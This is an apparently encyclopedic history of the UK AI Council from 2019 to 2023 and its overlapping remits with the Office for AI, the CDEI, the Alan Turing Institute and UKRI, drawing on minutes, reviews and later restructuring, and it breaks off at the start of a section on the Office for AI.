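# The UK AI Council and its relations with the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Alan Turing Institute and UKRI

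## The five bodies and what each was set up to do

The UK AI Council was a committee of outside experts that advised the British government on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2023. It had no legal powers and no staff of its own, and it worked alongside four other organisations. The Office for AI was the civil service unit that ran AI policy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised ministers on how to govern data and AI. The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the only one of the five that existed at the start of 2018, did research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funded research, and its AI funding went largely through its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

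### From one review to several bodies

The process began when the business department (BEIS) and the digital and culture department (DCMS) asked Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti how Britain could grow its AI industry. Hall was a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Pesenti soon afterwards became Facebook's vice president of AI. They reported in October 2017 with 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI.

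The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) states that government "should work with industry and experts to establish a UK AI Council" in order "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK". "Coordinate" is a stronger word than "advise", though the recommendation attached no powers to the role. Another recommendation was that the Alan Turing Institute, which five universities and EPSRC had founded as a centre for data science, "should become the national institute for artificial intelligence and data science" and be "truly national and no longer limited to five universities".

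Hall and Pesenti recommended neither a government AI office nor an ethics centre. Ministers added both a month later in the Industrial Strategy, their plan for the whole economy, as the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recounted in *AI in the UK* (2018). Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, told the committee that he wanted the Turing to take industrial sponsorship and work directly for companies, and that he did not want the same organisation to devise the ethical framework for them. This is a decent argument for separating the Turing from the CDEI, but it doesn't explain why the CDEI and the Council should be separate, since both were going to advise the government on AI.

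The Turing was chosen as the national institute for practical reasons. Pesenti told the Lords that Turing was one of the most recognised names in the field and that nobody was going to found a "Turing II". He also reported scepticism in industry about whether the institute was delivering. David Barber, a Turing fellow, said the institute had the appetite to do more on AI but lacked the money.

### What the Sector Deal created

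The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, published on 26 April 2018, made the plans more definite. It was an agreement with industry worth up to £0.95 billion, of which up to £603 million was new money from government, companies and universities. Hall and Pesenti signed the foreword alongside two cabinet ministers.

On paper, the Council had considerable authority. It would have "ministerial representation" and would "drive action, oversee implementation of the deal, galvanise industry, and advise government". The Office for AI would carry out the deal and report to the Council regularly. The CDEI would look after safe and ethical innovation.

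The UK government did not assign oversight of the deal clearly. In the passage on governance, it wrote that the Office for AI would lead oversight, and then that the Council would oversee the deal. Ministers would also hold "challenge sessions" on progress. The deal therefore had three overseers, including the Office for AI, which was also carrying out the work.

The timetable also slipped. The Council, which was supposed to oversee the deal, was due to hold its first meeting in the second quarter of 2018, but it did not meet in the deal's first year. In *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), the UK government still expected the first meeting by the summer of 2019. By the time of that report, the Office for AI had announced a £110 million skills package with UKRI and the Turing, and had finished a set of data-sharing pilots.

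The table shows the five bodies as they stood in 2019. The money figures come from 2018 announcements and cover different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Body | Founded | Legal form | Parent department | Staff or budget | Main task | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council | 2019 | Non-statutory committee | BEIS and DCMS | 22 unpaid members | Advise government and give the AI sector leadership | Advise only |
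| Office for AI | 2018 | Civil service unit | BEIS and DCMS, jointly | Civil servants | Carry out the Sector Deal and develop AI strategy | Draft policy and run programmes; ministers decided |
| CDEI | 2018 | Non-statutory advisory body | DCMS | £9 million | Advise on the governance of data and AI | Advise, and conduct its own reviews |
| The Turing | 2015 | Charity | None; public money came through EPSRC | £42 million from EPSRC, £30 million from partners | Serve as national institute for data science and AI | Research |
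| UKRI, including EPSRC | 2018 | Public body under an Act of Parliament | BEIS | £300 million from EPSRC for data science and AI research | Fund research and innovation | Spend |

Parliament created UKRI to bring the country's research funders into one organisation. Unlike the other four bodies, it was not set up with AI specifically in mind, but it held the research money. Besides the £300 million, EPSRC, one of those funders, was already funding 159 AI grants worth £83 million and was to distribute the new doctoral places in AI that the deal promised.

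### The Council's terms and its members

By the time ministers approved the Council's rules, the job of overseeing the Sector Deal had disappeared. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* describes a "non-statutory expert committee of independent members". Non-statutory means that ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament, so it had no legal powers and ministers could close it without going back to Parliament. It had five tasks:

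- to keep up a dialogue between industry, academia and government;
- to advise across government on priorities, opportunities and challenges;
- to share expertise in research and development;
- to watch for new AI technologies and their effects;
- to work on the public's perception of AI.

None of these involves holding anyone to account for delivery. Pesenti had told the Lords that he expected the Council to report every year on Britain's progress against agreed measures, but the terms contain no such duty. "Ministerial representation" had become a commitment that ministers would attend at least once a year. The Council did get one useful procedural right: departments had to respond to its recommendations at its next meeting, though they did not have to accept them.

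The Council's members were unpaid. They met quarterly for half a day, and the UK government expected about two days' work a quarter from each of them, with no deputies allowed. For 22 members, that comes to about 176 days a year, which is less than one full-time official works. Sustained drafting or analysis had to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the Office for AI, whose civil servants acted as the Council's secretariat.

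Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology company CognitionX and its CogX festival, chaired the Council. The two secretaries of state invited her, and then joined her in inviting the members. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* lists the first 22, with people from DeepMind, Microsoft, Mastercard, Ocado and the BBC as well as several universities. Hall was among them. Three came from the neighbouring bodies:

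- Adrian Smith, director and chief executive of the Turing;
- Sir Mark Walport, chief executive of UKRI;
- Dame Patricia Hodgson, a member of the CDEI's board.

Under the Council's terms, members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity" and did not represent their employers, so the Council was not a coordinating board of organisations. Walport, for example, could tell the Council what he thought about research funding but could not commit UKRI to anything there.

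Under this rule, Walport and Hodgson kept their places on the Council after leaving the organisations that had made them useful as links. The UK government's *AI Council* page, which records the last meeting on 21 June 2023, lists them among the final members as formerly of UKRI and formerly of the CDEI, respectively. Smith was the only one of the three who still had his post.

### The Lords' warning and the government's answer

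The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, ten days before the Sector Deal, so it had to judge the new bodies from announcements and ministers' evidence. It found the announcements unclear about how the Council and the Office for AI would be set up or might work. One witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" before ministers announced three more. The committee agreed that the institutional landscape needed to be much clearer.

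It recommended that the Office for AI write a national policy framework, under the Council's oversight, to stop the institutions from "overlapping and conflicting with one another". The Office should also coordinate the work of the Council, the CDEI, the Turing and the GovTech Catalyst, a team that helped technology firms develop tools for public services. The new AI bodies should agree their work programmes with one another every quarter and open them to public scrutiny. A cabinet member should have clear responsibility for all of this work.

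This is circular, since the Office would coordinate the Council while the Council oversaw the Office's framework. UKRI is missing from the list of bodies to coordinate, although it paid for much of the research. The committee also proposed joint tasks itself, but with a clear lead. For example, it wanted the CDEI to lead in drawing up an ethical code for AI, with input from the Council and the Turing, and the Turing to lead in developing conversion courses with the Council.

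The government was vaguer about that in June 2018. Some of the work it did divide plainly in the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018):

- The CDEI, with its £9 million, would supply independent expert advice on safe and ethical innovation.
- The Office for AI would be the Council's secretariat, and would join the CDEI in supporting a group of ministers on future regulation.
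- The Council would consider how businesses should tell people that an AI system was making decisions about them, and whether people could opt out.
- The Turing would support the Office's efforts at coordination and help universities turn research into products.
- UKRI would go on checking the ethics of research proposals through peer review, and would explore with government how to pay for the Turing's wider remit.

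Elsewhere in the reply, the UK government asked the Office for AI, the CDEI and the Council to work together on creating data trusts, which are agreed frameworks that let organisations share data safely. The three were also to explore fair access to public data and address concerns about who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The government named no lead body for any of this work. It was inconsistent about data trusts, because later in the reply it gave the design work to only the CDEI and the Office for AI.

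The Office for AI tested data trusts with the non-profit Open Data Institute and Innovate UK, which is part of UKRI. They ran three pilots, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, and published the findings in April 2019, before the AI Council's first meeting.

The government did not really answer the proposal for quarterly agreement on work programmes. It counted the proposal among nine recommendations concerning the CDEI, which it said it had answered in part or left out because a consultation on the CDEI was about to begin. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) records that this consultation brought further complaints of a crowded field. In its reply, the government reported the Turing's view that coordination was vital and said that the Office, the CDEI and the Council would "collectively" make sure it met its AI goals. It also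 said it might need to revisit the reporting structures once the new bodies were running.

This was perhaps excusable in June 2018, when the Council had no members and the CDEI had no permanent board. But it meant that the only concrete mechanism proposed for preventing overlap lapsed through inaction just as the bodies were taking shape.

### How the arrangement looked in 2020

By March 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards in public office, had been studying the use of AI in public services. In a blog post that month, *AI in the UK*, it put "four new institutions" at the centre of the country's AI strategy: the Turing, the Office for AI, the CDEI and the Council, with UKRI again absent.

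The committee saw a definite function for three of the four bodies. The Turing brought together academics from 13 universities, the Office for AI was to implement the Sector Deal, and the committee considered the CDEI the best placed to help regulators cope with AI. It described the Council in a single sentence, as an independent group of experts that advised government on policy and research.

A month earlier, the Committee on Standards in Public Life had called the work of the Office for AI, the Turing, the CDEI and the data protection regulator "commendable" in the summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020). The Council was not on that list, but it was less than a year into its work, so the omission may reflect its age more than its performance. The committee also backed the government's intention to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, which would have given it a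 legal standing that the Council, the other advisory body, lacked.

The overlap that worried the Lords in 2018 also remained. At the end of 2020, the House of Lords Liaison Committee reviewed the earlier recommendations and concluded that the government still needed to coordinate its AI policy better, according to Computer Weekly's *Government can't be complacent with AI, says Lords report*.

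## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: two advisers on ethics, data and regulation

The government consulted on the CDEI in the summer of 2018 and received more than 100 responses, including ones from the Turing and UKRI. Many respondents wanted the CDEI to work closely with the Office for AI and the Council without duplicating their work. They also wanted all three bodies to explain how their roles related to one another, since the same companies, charities and researchers would probably be dealing with all of them.

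In its reply that November, the UK government gave this job to the CDEI, which was to publish a strategy by spring 2019 explaining how it would work with the other two, including any formal memorandum of understanding. The reply contained no matching instruction for the Council or the Office for AI, and the Council's terms of reference don't mention the CDEI.

The strategy came out on time, and one short passage did what the government had asked. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) describes the Council and the Office for AI as responsible for promoting the AI sector as a whole, while the CDEI concentrates on ethics and governance. The CDEI would advise the other two wherever promoting AI raised ethical or governance questions. The strategy's only example is the advice the CDEI was already giving the Office for AI on data trust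 pilots.

The CDEI said it would publish memoranda with some of its partners, but it mentioned none with either body. It also proposed no joint meetings, shared plans or way of deciding which adviser would lead on subjects they had in common. But it could hardly have agreed anything with the Council, which would not meet for another six months.

### The two remits

The tasks of the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation do not closely follow a division between promotion and ethics, although that division is reasonable.

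| Subject | CDEI | AI Council |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | New data and AI technologies, and what they mean for governance | New AI technologies, their uses and their impact |
| Data sharing | Identify and assess ethical, effective frameworks | Explore how to build and use safe, legal and ethical frameworks |
| Public attitudes | Find out what people think about data and AI | Raise confidence in AI and counter negative perceptions |
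| Regulation | Look for gaps in the rules; advise government and regulators | No specific task, only general advice on responsible adoption |
| Government's reply to advice | Within six months | At the next quarterly meeting |

The two remits are nearly the same on horizon scanning. Data sharing was not in the Council's terms, but it became one of its three main areas of focus, and it is hard to tell the two bodies apart on this too.

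The two bodies' roles were more clearly divided on public attitudes. The CDEI was supposed to listen to the public, while the Council was supposed to persuade it. The government had refused to let the CDEI run large education campaigns, and the CDEI wrote that it was not a promoter of technology or the industry.

### Staff, reviews and replies

The larger difference was capacity. The Council had only its members' unpaid time. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's staff grew from three in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, according to its *Two year review* (2021).

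In the 2018 Budget, ministers also commissioned the CDEI to review online targeting (the use of personal data to decide what people see online) and bias in decisions made with algorithms. The CDEI assigned about a quarter of its resources to each review in its first work programme (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2019), and another 15% to identifying the main opportunities and risks of new technology. This last task was similar to the horizon scanning that the Council had to fit into its meetings.

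Both reviews came out late, in February and November 2020. On targeting, the CDEI recommended that a regulator oversee the systems that social media platforms use to recommend content, with powers to demand information and audit algorithms. It also advised the communications, data protection and competition regulators to coordinate, and they later set up a joint forum. The CDEI judged that ministers had adopted the spirit of its accountability recommendations in the draft Online Safety Bill. This is its own account of its influence, but the recommendations are specific enough to compare with the bill.

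On paper, the Council was entitled to a faster reply than the CDEI, since its next meeting was normally about three months away. But the government had to answer the CDEI in public, and the minister had to lay the CDEI's annual report before Parliament. Departments could answer the Council in a closed meeting, and the secretariat published only a summary of it. An outsider could therefore see when the government missed the CDEI's deadline, but would have had trouble seeing when it missed the Council's.

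### Data sharing

Data sharing is a good test of how much the overlap mattered. In 2018 the government asked the Office for AI, the CDEI and the Council to work together on data trusts without naming a lead, but in practice the Office for AI took the lead. The UK government's press release *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* announced the Office's project with the Open Data Institute alongside the CDEI's first board and the coming AI Council.

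The government put more than £700,000 into the programme. The pilots had finished by the end of March 2019, according to the Open Data Institute, and the Council had not yet met.

The Council discussed data trusts at its first meeting, on 9 September 2019. Members thought them worth developing further and set up a working group on data, led by two members, the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence and Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organisation Luminate (AI Council, 2019, minutes). That December the group planned to map the barriers to organisations sharing data and to collect the results of earlier public dialogues by sector. It would draw on volunteers, as more than 500 people and organisations had answered the Council's call for help with its working groups (AI Council, 2019).

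CDEI staff were already doing similar work for the public sector. They were studying how data moved between public bodies and what hindered this, such as tax officials having to wait for changes in the law before they could share data. They published the results in July 2020.

Patricia Hodgson and Kriti Sharma, who sat on both the CDEI's board and the Council, missed the December meeting. The minutes do not mention the CDEI's study, but they are brief, so someone may have raised it. The arrangement did not ensure that anyone would.

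The Council's main product on data came from elsewhere. In 2019 Hall convened a separate group of lawyers, technologists and policy specialists to look at how the law could support responsible data sharing. The result was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), which the institute, an independent research body on data and AI, published jointly with the Council. The group compared three options:

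- In a data trust, people hand their data rights to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interest.
- In a data cooperative, members pool their data and run the organisation themselves.
- Under corporate and contractual arrangements, organisations share data on agreed terms, with an independent steward to oversee its use.

It is unclear how much of this work the Council did. In September 2020 the AI Council (2020) said that "a handful of Council members" attended the working group, and invited members to look at a draft and consider whether the Council could endorse it. Six months later the Council was a joint publisher of the work. Hall chaired both the working group and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which probably made joint publication easier.

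The group was nonetheless the closest anyone came to the joint work that the government had asked for in 2018. It included Hall, Lawrence, Tisné, a senior policy adviser from the CDEI and two people from the Open Data Institute, but no one from the Office for AI. Hall and two colleagues set up the group on their own initiative rather than through any procedure linking the bodies.

The bodies duplicated less work than their remits suggest. The Office for AI tested data trusts, the CDEI studied obstacles inside the public sector, and Hall's group worked out the legal options. The handover between them was weak. Hall hoped the report would lead to pilot projects, and four months later the CDEI made piloting new forms of data stewardship one of its priorities. But the CDEI did not cite the joint report when it announced this, and its only reference to the Council by name was a sentence on how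 the Council was created.

### Regulation

The CDEI had a stronger claim to advise on regulation. By 2021 it had concluded that the government should help existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors rather than create a single new AI regulator. It was also working on AI assurance, the ways outside parties can check whether an AI system is safe, fair and compliant with the rules. In the National AI Strategy, the government committed to publishing the CDEI's roadmap for building an assurance industry. In October 2021, when the roadmap was close to publication, staff told the board that it would cover common standards and the shortage of skills among assurance providers (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021).

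The Office for AI was meanwhile preparing a white paper on AI regulation and consulted both boards. On 25 January 2022 the Office's deputy head, Nick Swanson, explained the paper's aims to the CDEI's board. CDEI staff then presented the parts they were helping to shape, and board members spoke well of the options, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022).

The Council discussed the white paper three months later, on 28 April, in an hour-long online meeting that also covered a separate plan for carrying out the National AI Strategy. Eleven members attended and nine sent apologies. The AI Council (2022) recorded that members supported the white paper's direction and asked for consistency with the reform of data protection law. They also warned that coordination between regulators would be critical because the regulators' remits were likely to overlap. The Council's remit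 arguably overlapped with the CDEI's too, so the two advisers also needed to coordinate.

So CDEI staff were helping to write the policy, while the Council was reacting to one that others had been developing for months. The second consultation may still have been worth holding, since the Council included people from companies, such as DeepMind and BT, that would be subject to the rules. But neither meeting's minutes mention the other board's views, and it is hard to find a point on which officials had to choose between the two bodies' advice.

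The government published the white paper in March 2023. On 20 June the Office for AI returned to the CDEI's board to present the regulatory framework and the next steps. One of the officials presenting, Sam Cannicott, had been on the CDEI's staff the year before. The board discussed how to monitor and evaluate the framework without clear regulatory oversight, and asked officials to involve a wide range of people early (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The Council held its last meeting on 21 June.

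### Members in common

The two advisers had no formal procedure for coordinating, so they relied heavily on people who belonged to both. Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, was the obvious link because the Council listed her under the CDEI's name. Sharma was also a link, but a less visible one, because the Council listed her under her organisation, AI for Good.

At first this worked quickly. Both attended the Council's first meeting, where members suggested working with the CDEI on promoting AI ethics to the public. Three days later the CDEI's board met in Edinburgh and discussed the Council's meeting, a discussion that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) recorded in a single line. This was much faster than the quarterly agreement of work programmes that the Lords had proposed. Information about the meeting reached the CDEI's board, but there is no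 sign that either body changed its plans as a result.

A year later the link looked weaker. In September 2020, Council members questioned the minister, John Whittingdale, about the CDEI's "ongoing role", with Hodgson in the meeting. That December, the acting head of the Office for AI told the Council, in a list of updates, that the CDEI had published its review of algorithmic bias. The AI Council (2020) recorded no discussion of it. Hodgson was present again, and she and Sharma had both attended the CDEI's board meeting a week earlier. The CDEI had planned to put a quarter of its first year's resources into the review, and bias in automated decisions was directly relevant to the Council, which advised on the responsible adoption of AI.

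The link then broke for a time. The CDEI's first board finished its term in 2021, and nobody at the new board's first meeting that October sat on the Council. Lawrence restored the link when he joined the board, which heard of his appointment in January 2022. He was better placed than Hodgson or Sharma had been because he had led the Council's work on data and helped write the joint report. He also attended both of the 2022 meetings on the white paper, and by June 2023 he was chairing the CDEI's board. But Council members had no duty to report back to anyone, so the link depended on one person's attendance and memory.

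### The end of the CDEI's board

The government had intended to give the CDEI a basis in law after a trial period, and many respondents to the 2018 consultation thought this would make it more independent. The board discussed possible powers, legal forms and funding in September 2019. In February 2020 the CDEI's chair, Roger Taylor, still stressed to a group of parliamentarians that a basis in law was important (Policy Connect, 2020). The CDEI never received one, and its 2021 review did not mention the subject.

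The board's own standing seems to have declined too. In 2019 it oversaw the CDEI's work and was accountable for it, but the board that met from October 2021 was advisory. This advisory board had an interim chair when it began and another, Lawrence, when it closed on 9 September 2023, eleven weeks after the Council's last meeting.

At their final meeting, four days before the closure, members heard that the government's new emphasis on AI safety was drawing CDEI staff into other work, including the coming AI Safety Summit and a reply to a Lords inquiry into large language models. They worried that this would leave too few people for algorithmic transparency, the CDEI's programme to get public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms. They also found the term "AI safety" ambiguous, and staff explained that for the summit it meant long-term risks from the most advanced systems. Whittingdale,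 again a minister, attended part of the meeting. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) recorded that members told him they were concerned about how the CDEI's work would find support among the department's competing AI priorities.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) lost its outside advisers but kept its civil servants, so its programmes could continue. The AI Council had no staff of its own to carry on its work when it closed. In the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), Marion Oswald, a departing board member, hoped that the CDEI would keep its "distinct identity". The government later renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

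Ministers have since appointed an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, under Lord Vallance, to direct AI strategy, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce will also lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. Helping public bodies to use AI responsibly was one of the CDEI's three priorities in 2021, so by 2026 at least part of its former remit had moved to the prime minister's office.

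## The Alan Turing Institute and UKRI: advice on research from a body without a research budget

The division of labour was clearer in research than in ethics or regulation. UKRI funded research, and the Alan Turing Institute carried some of it out. The Council could press ministers for a bigger research budget, but it could not award grants or commission projects.

The main exception was the Turing AI Fellowships, which carried the institute's name and were meant to attract leading researchers to Britain and keep them there. The AI Council's January 2021 report, *AI Roadmap*, described them as a partnership between UKRI, the Office for AI and the Turing, and called for the programme to grow.

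### UKRI's AI Review

UKRI was also preparing an AI Review with its own vision for the field. On 9 March 2020 a UKRI official presented it to the Council and explained how the Council could help connect the review to the rest of Britain's work on AI. Members discussed how the review reflected their working groups' efforts, and how to build what the Council recorded as a "structural connection" between UKRI's ambitions and the wider field. Walport, then still UKRI's chief executive, and Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, sent apologies. The chair explained that last-minute emergency meetings had kept some members away.

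The later minutes mention no standing arrangement of that kind, but the two bodies began to coordinate what they told the government. In September 2020 a representative of EPSRC, presumably its executive chair Dame Lynn Gladden, described UKRI's preparations for the coming spending review, in which the Treasury would set budgets. These preparations included the AI Review and the growth of the Turing. According to the minutes, the representative said UKRI's vision fitted well with the Council's forthcoming Roadmap and welcomed the work done "to align messages between the two groups".

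Aligning the messages was a sensible tactic, because the Treasury was more likely to listen if the funder and a panel with members from Microsoft and Mastercard asked for the same things. But it made the Council less useful as a check on UKRI. Ministers could already get UKRI's opinion directly, and outside experts were useful partly because they might disagree with it. The minutes don't show who changed what to align the messages, so the Council may have influenced UKRI as much as the reverse.

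### What the Roadmap asked for

Three of the Roadmap's 16 recommendations were about research. In the first, the AI Council (2021) urged the government to increase public investment in AI and make it sustainable, to secure access to talent from around the world, and to build on the suggestions in UKRI's AI Review. Council members had seen a presentation of the review ten months earlier, but UKRI had not yet published it, so other readers could not check what those suggestions were.

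The second recommendation was to "cement" the Turing as a truly national institute, with regional investments and assured long-term public funding. Hall and Pesenti had proposed the national role in 2017, and the Council thought the institute had only partly fulfilled it. The Council praised the Turing for attracting 77 new fellows in a year, bringing the total to 369, but wrote that the original membership model had inadvertently excluded excellent research teams across the four nations.

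As a remedy, the Council proposed making the Turing the headquarters of a national network of physical or virtual hubs. The hubs would do research, help local firms use it, and train people through apprenticeships and reskilling. Steady funding would let the institute plan ahead and take a lead on AI security and ethics. The institute could also work on explainable AI (systems whose decisions people can understand) and on machine learning from small data sets.

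The third recommendation concerned "moonshots", risky programmes built around a single hard goal. The Council suggested explainable AI and new materials for storing energy as possible goals.

The Council did not say how much funding the Turing should receive or how long "long term" should be, so it is hard to judge what amount would have met its recommendation. It pointed to spending abroad, including Germany's €3.1 billion for AI up to 2025 and a US plan to spend $1 billion over five years on 12 new institutes for AI and quantum computing. It was more specific about training, where it saw enough demand to justify five to ten times as many places as the 2017 review had proposed.

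### The chief executives' attendance

The secretariat published 13 sets of minutes, which show how often Smith, Walport and Dame Ottoline Leyser attended. Leyser was to succeed Walport at the end of June 2020, according to STFC (2022), one of UKRI's research councils.

| Person | Position at the time | Meetings with published minutes | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Smith | Director of the Turing | 13 | 3 |
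| Mark Walport | Chief executive of UKRI | 4 | 1 |
| Mark Walport | Formerly of UKRI | 9 | 7 |
| Ottoline Leyser | Chief executive of UKRI | 9 | 6 |

Smith attended an informal meeting in December 2019, before the general election, and the meetings in May and September 2021. He sent apologies for the other ten meetings, from the AI Council's first in September 2019 to its last in June 2023. The UK government expected members to attend most meetings, and at least two a year. On the published record, he met the two-meeting minimum only in 2021.

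The record probably has gaps. Quarterly meetings would have produced about 16 sets of minutes, and there are none between September 2021 and April 2022 or between September 2022 and April 2023. The AI Council recorded that in April 2022 its chair summarised an informal meeting held on 8 April, which has no published minutes. Smith may have attended that meeting or others. The minutes give no reasons for his absences, and he may have contributed between meetings.

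Walport attended one of four Council meetings while he ran UKRI and seven of nine after he left, when he could no longer act on the Council's advice. Two of the three meetings he missed as chief executive fell in the first months of the pandemic, so the difference may have little to do with how much he valued the Council.

Leyser first appears in March 2021, when she joined an AI Council meeting partway through as an observer. She also observed the next three meetings, which let her hear the AI Council's advice while she was in a position to use it. By April 2023 the AI Council was listing her as a member, and it did so again in June. But the UK government's final membership list does not include her, so it is unclear whether ministers ever appointed her or the secretariat had put her name under a different heading.

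Nick Jennings, a member of the AI Council from its first meeting, also sat on EPSRC's governing council, as EPSRC's *Draft Minutes of the Council Meeting Held 5–6 July 2022* (2023) show. Gladden was at that meeting as well, and two months later she and Jennings both attended the AI Council's meeting.

### The conflict of interest

The Council recommended assured public funding for the institute Smith ran. The Council's terms barred members from using it to promote their own interests or "those of connected persons, firms, businesses or other organisations". A director who argued at the Council for his own institute's funding would have come close to breaking that rule.

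A director benefits when his institute receives more money, so the usual reply that members sat as individuals describes how they were supposed to speak but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The terms addressed the conflict more directly by requiring members to declare and resolve their interests. The secretariat normally left speakers' names out of its summaries but could make an exception to record a conflict, though none of the 13 sets of minutes records one.

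That doesn't show that Smith broke the rules. He was absent in June 2020, when the AI Council decided to write a Roadmap, in September, when members broadly agreed that the Turing should grow into a nationwide brand supporting regional networks, and in December, when they discussed the nearly finished document. But he had not formally withdrawn from the discussion. Members had agreed to do the drafting outside meetings, and the minutes don't show whether Smith took part.

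The content of the recommendation is better evidence that he did not steer it. The Council told the Turing to change a membership model that favoured its existing partner universities, and the institute would have had little reason to arrange such criticism of itself. Hall had also argued for the national role before the Council existed, and more than 100 outside experts contributed to the Roadmap.

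Smith's interest was also public, since the secretariat printed his affiliation beside his name. The same concern applied, less strongly, to the Council's university professors, whose employers could expect to gain from higher research spending. A short declaration of interests beside the research recommendations would have addressed most of this concern.

### What the Turing did for the Council

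The Turing gave the Council practical help that its unpaid members could not easily have provided. In May 2021, with Smith present, the Council heard that the institute had agreed to host a survey of people who research, develop or use AI, and to help analyse the answers. The survey was to inform the National AI Strategy, which the Office for AI was writing. techUK's *AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey* (2021) invited responses on 25 May, and the Turing ran the survey in June.

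The survey received more than 400 responses. Its questions followed the Roadmap's four themes, according to the OECD's *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report* (2025), and the Turing and the Council released the data behind the report's charts.

The survey was a reasonable way to hear from more people than the Council could meet, but it was a weak test of the Roadmap. People in the field chose whether to answer, so the respondents were not a representative sample, and the themes steered them towards subjects the Council had already picked. The Turing also had an interest in the research and innovation theme, which included the Council's case for funding the institute.

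The summary came out in the week of the Council's 9 September 2021 meeting, and the government published the strategy later that month. Officials told the Council that the Roadmap and the survey had both given them valuable findings. The officials had probably seen the responses before the summary appeared, but the public had very little time to compare the two documents.

UKRI and the Turing soon ran another survey. In March 2022, CEDA's *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022) asked researchers in universities and industry what computing power, data and skills they needed. The consultancy Technopolis was doing the review for the Turing and UKRI, and CEDA's notice doesn't mention the Council. The survey was narrower than the 2021 one, but some of the same people probably answered both.

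By September 2022 the Turing was also advising on policy. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu of the institute told the Council about its report *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, on regulators' ability to handle the technology. Members replied that regulators should be free to decide how to cover their own sectors, and that the government had to make sure regulators had the expertise. The AI Council recorded that members also wanted everyone in the field to use the same terms. Smith, the institute's director, sent apologies again, so the institute's access to the Council did not depend on him.

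Later in the same meeting James Dracott, UKRI's head of AI and robotics, described funding for the Turing to help connect researchers, innovators and people who use AI in practice. This work was close to the Council's own task of keeping industry, academia and government talking to one another. The Council still had better access to ministers, but the Turing, unlike the Council, now had money to bring the field together. The minutes record no response from members. The Council held its last meeting nine months later, though the minutes do not connect its closure with this funding.

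### The Turing since the Roadmap

The government adopted some of the Council's research advice fairly quickly. The *National AI Strategy* (2021) included a section on a new approach to AI research. The University of Birmingham noted that the strategy announced no new investment, but that October the chancellor doubled the number of Turing awards for world-leading researchers. The university also expected UKRI's new programme to create regional and national networks linked to the Turing, similar to the hubs in the Roadmap. UKRI had been discussing the institute's growth since at least 2020, so the idea did not come solely from the Council.

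The Turing's own plans remained broad. Its "Turing 2.0" strategy of March 2023 gave the institute's purpose as making great leaps in research "to change the world for the better" (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). In 2024 it received a new settlement of £100 million. By May 2025 it was nevertheless preparing for large-scale redundancies and planning to cut a quarter of its research projects, according to a hostile essay reposted in *How not to build an AI Institute* (Muffett, 2025). The new money had evidently not given the institute the confidence to plan that the Council had hoped for.

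In its report for the year to March 2025, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) still presented defence and national security, environment and health as its main areas of work. It then shifted towards defence, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, staff first heard that health and environment projects might continue with non-government money, and later that the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities. Managers also allegedly told them that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The report on regulators that the Turing had brought to the Council in 2022 was policy work of this kind.

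UKRI's own *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* followed in 2026. Its independent panel found clear scientific excellence but judged the institute's value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. It also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which it would have independently assessed.

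The Council wanted an institute that served universities, businesses, civil groups and the public sector across the country, with funding secure enough to plan on, whereas the panel wanted a narrower one under closer financial scrutiny. The Roadmap did, however, include a recommendation on using AI for defence and security, and it named the National Cyber Security Centre as one possible model for the Turing's hubs.

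George Williamson was running the Turing by October 2026. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head* (Stan, 2026) reported his argument that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it now depends on. *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 30 November 2026) reported that a further review had found the institute heading in the right direction after a turbulent period.

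The Turing AI Fellowships still cover a wider range of subjects than the Alan Turing Institute does. In 2026 UKRI funded 20 new fellows, whose subjects include personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety.

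## The Office for AI: secretariat, client and route to ministers

The Office for AI was closer to the Council than the other bodies were, because its civil servants were the only staff the Council had. They also developed the policies that the Council was supposed to improve, so they often received its advice.

### The terms in practice

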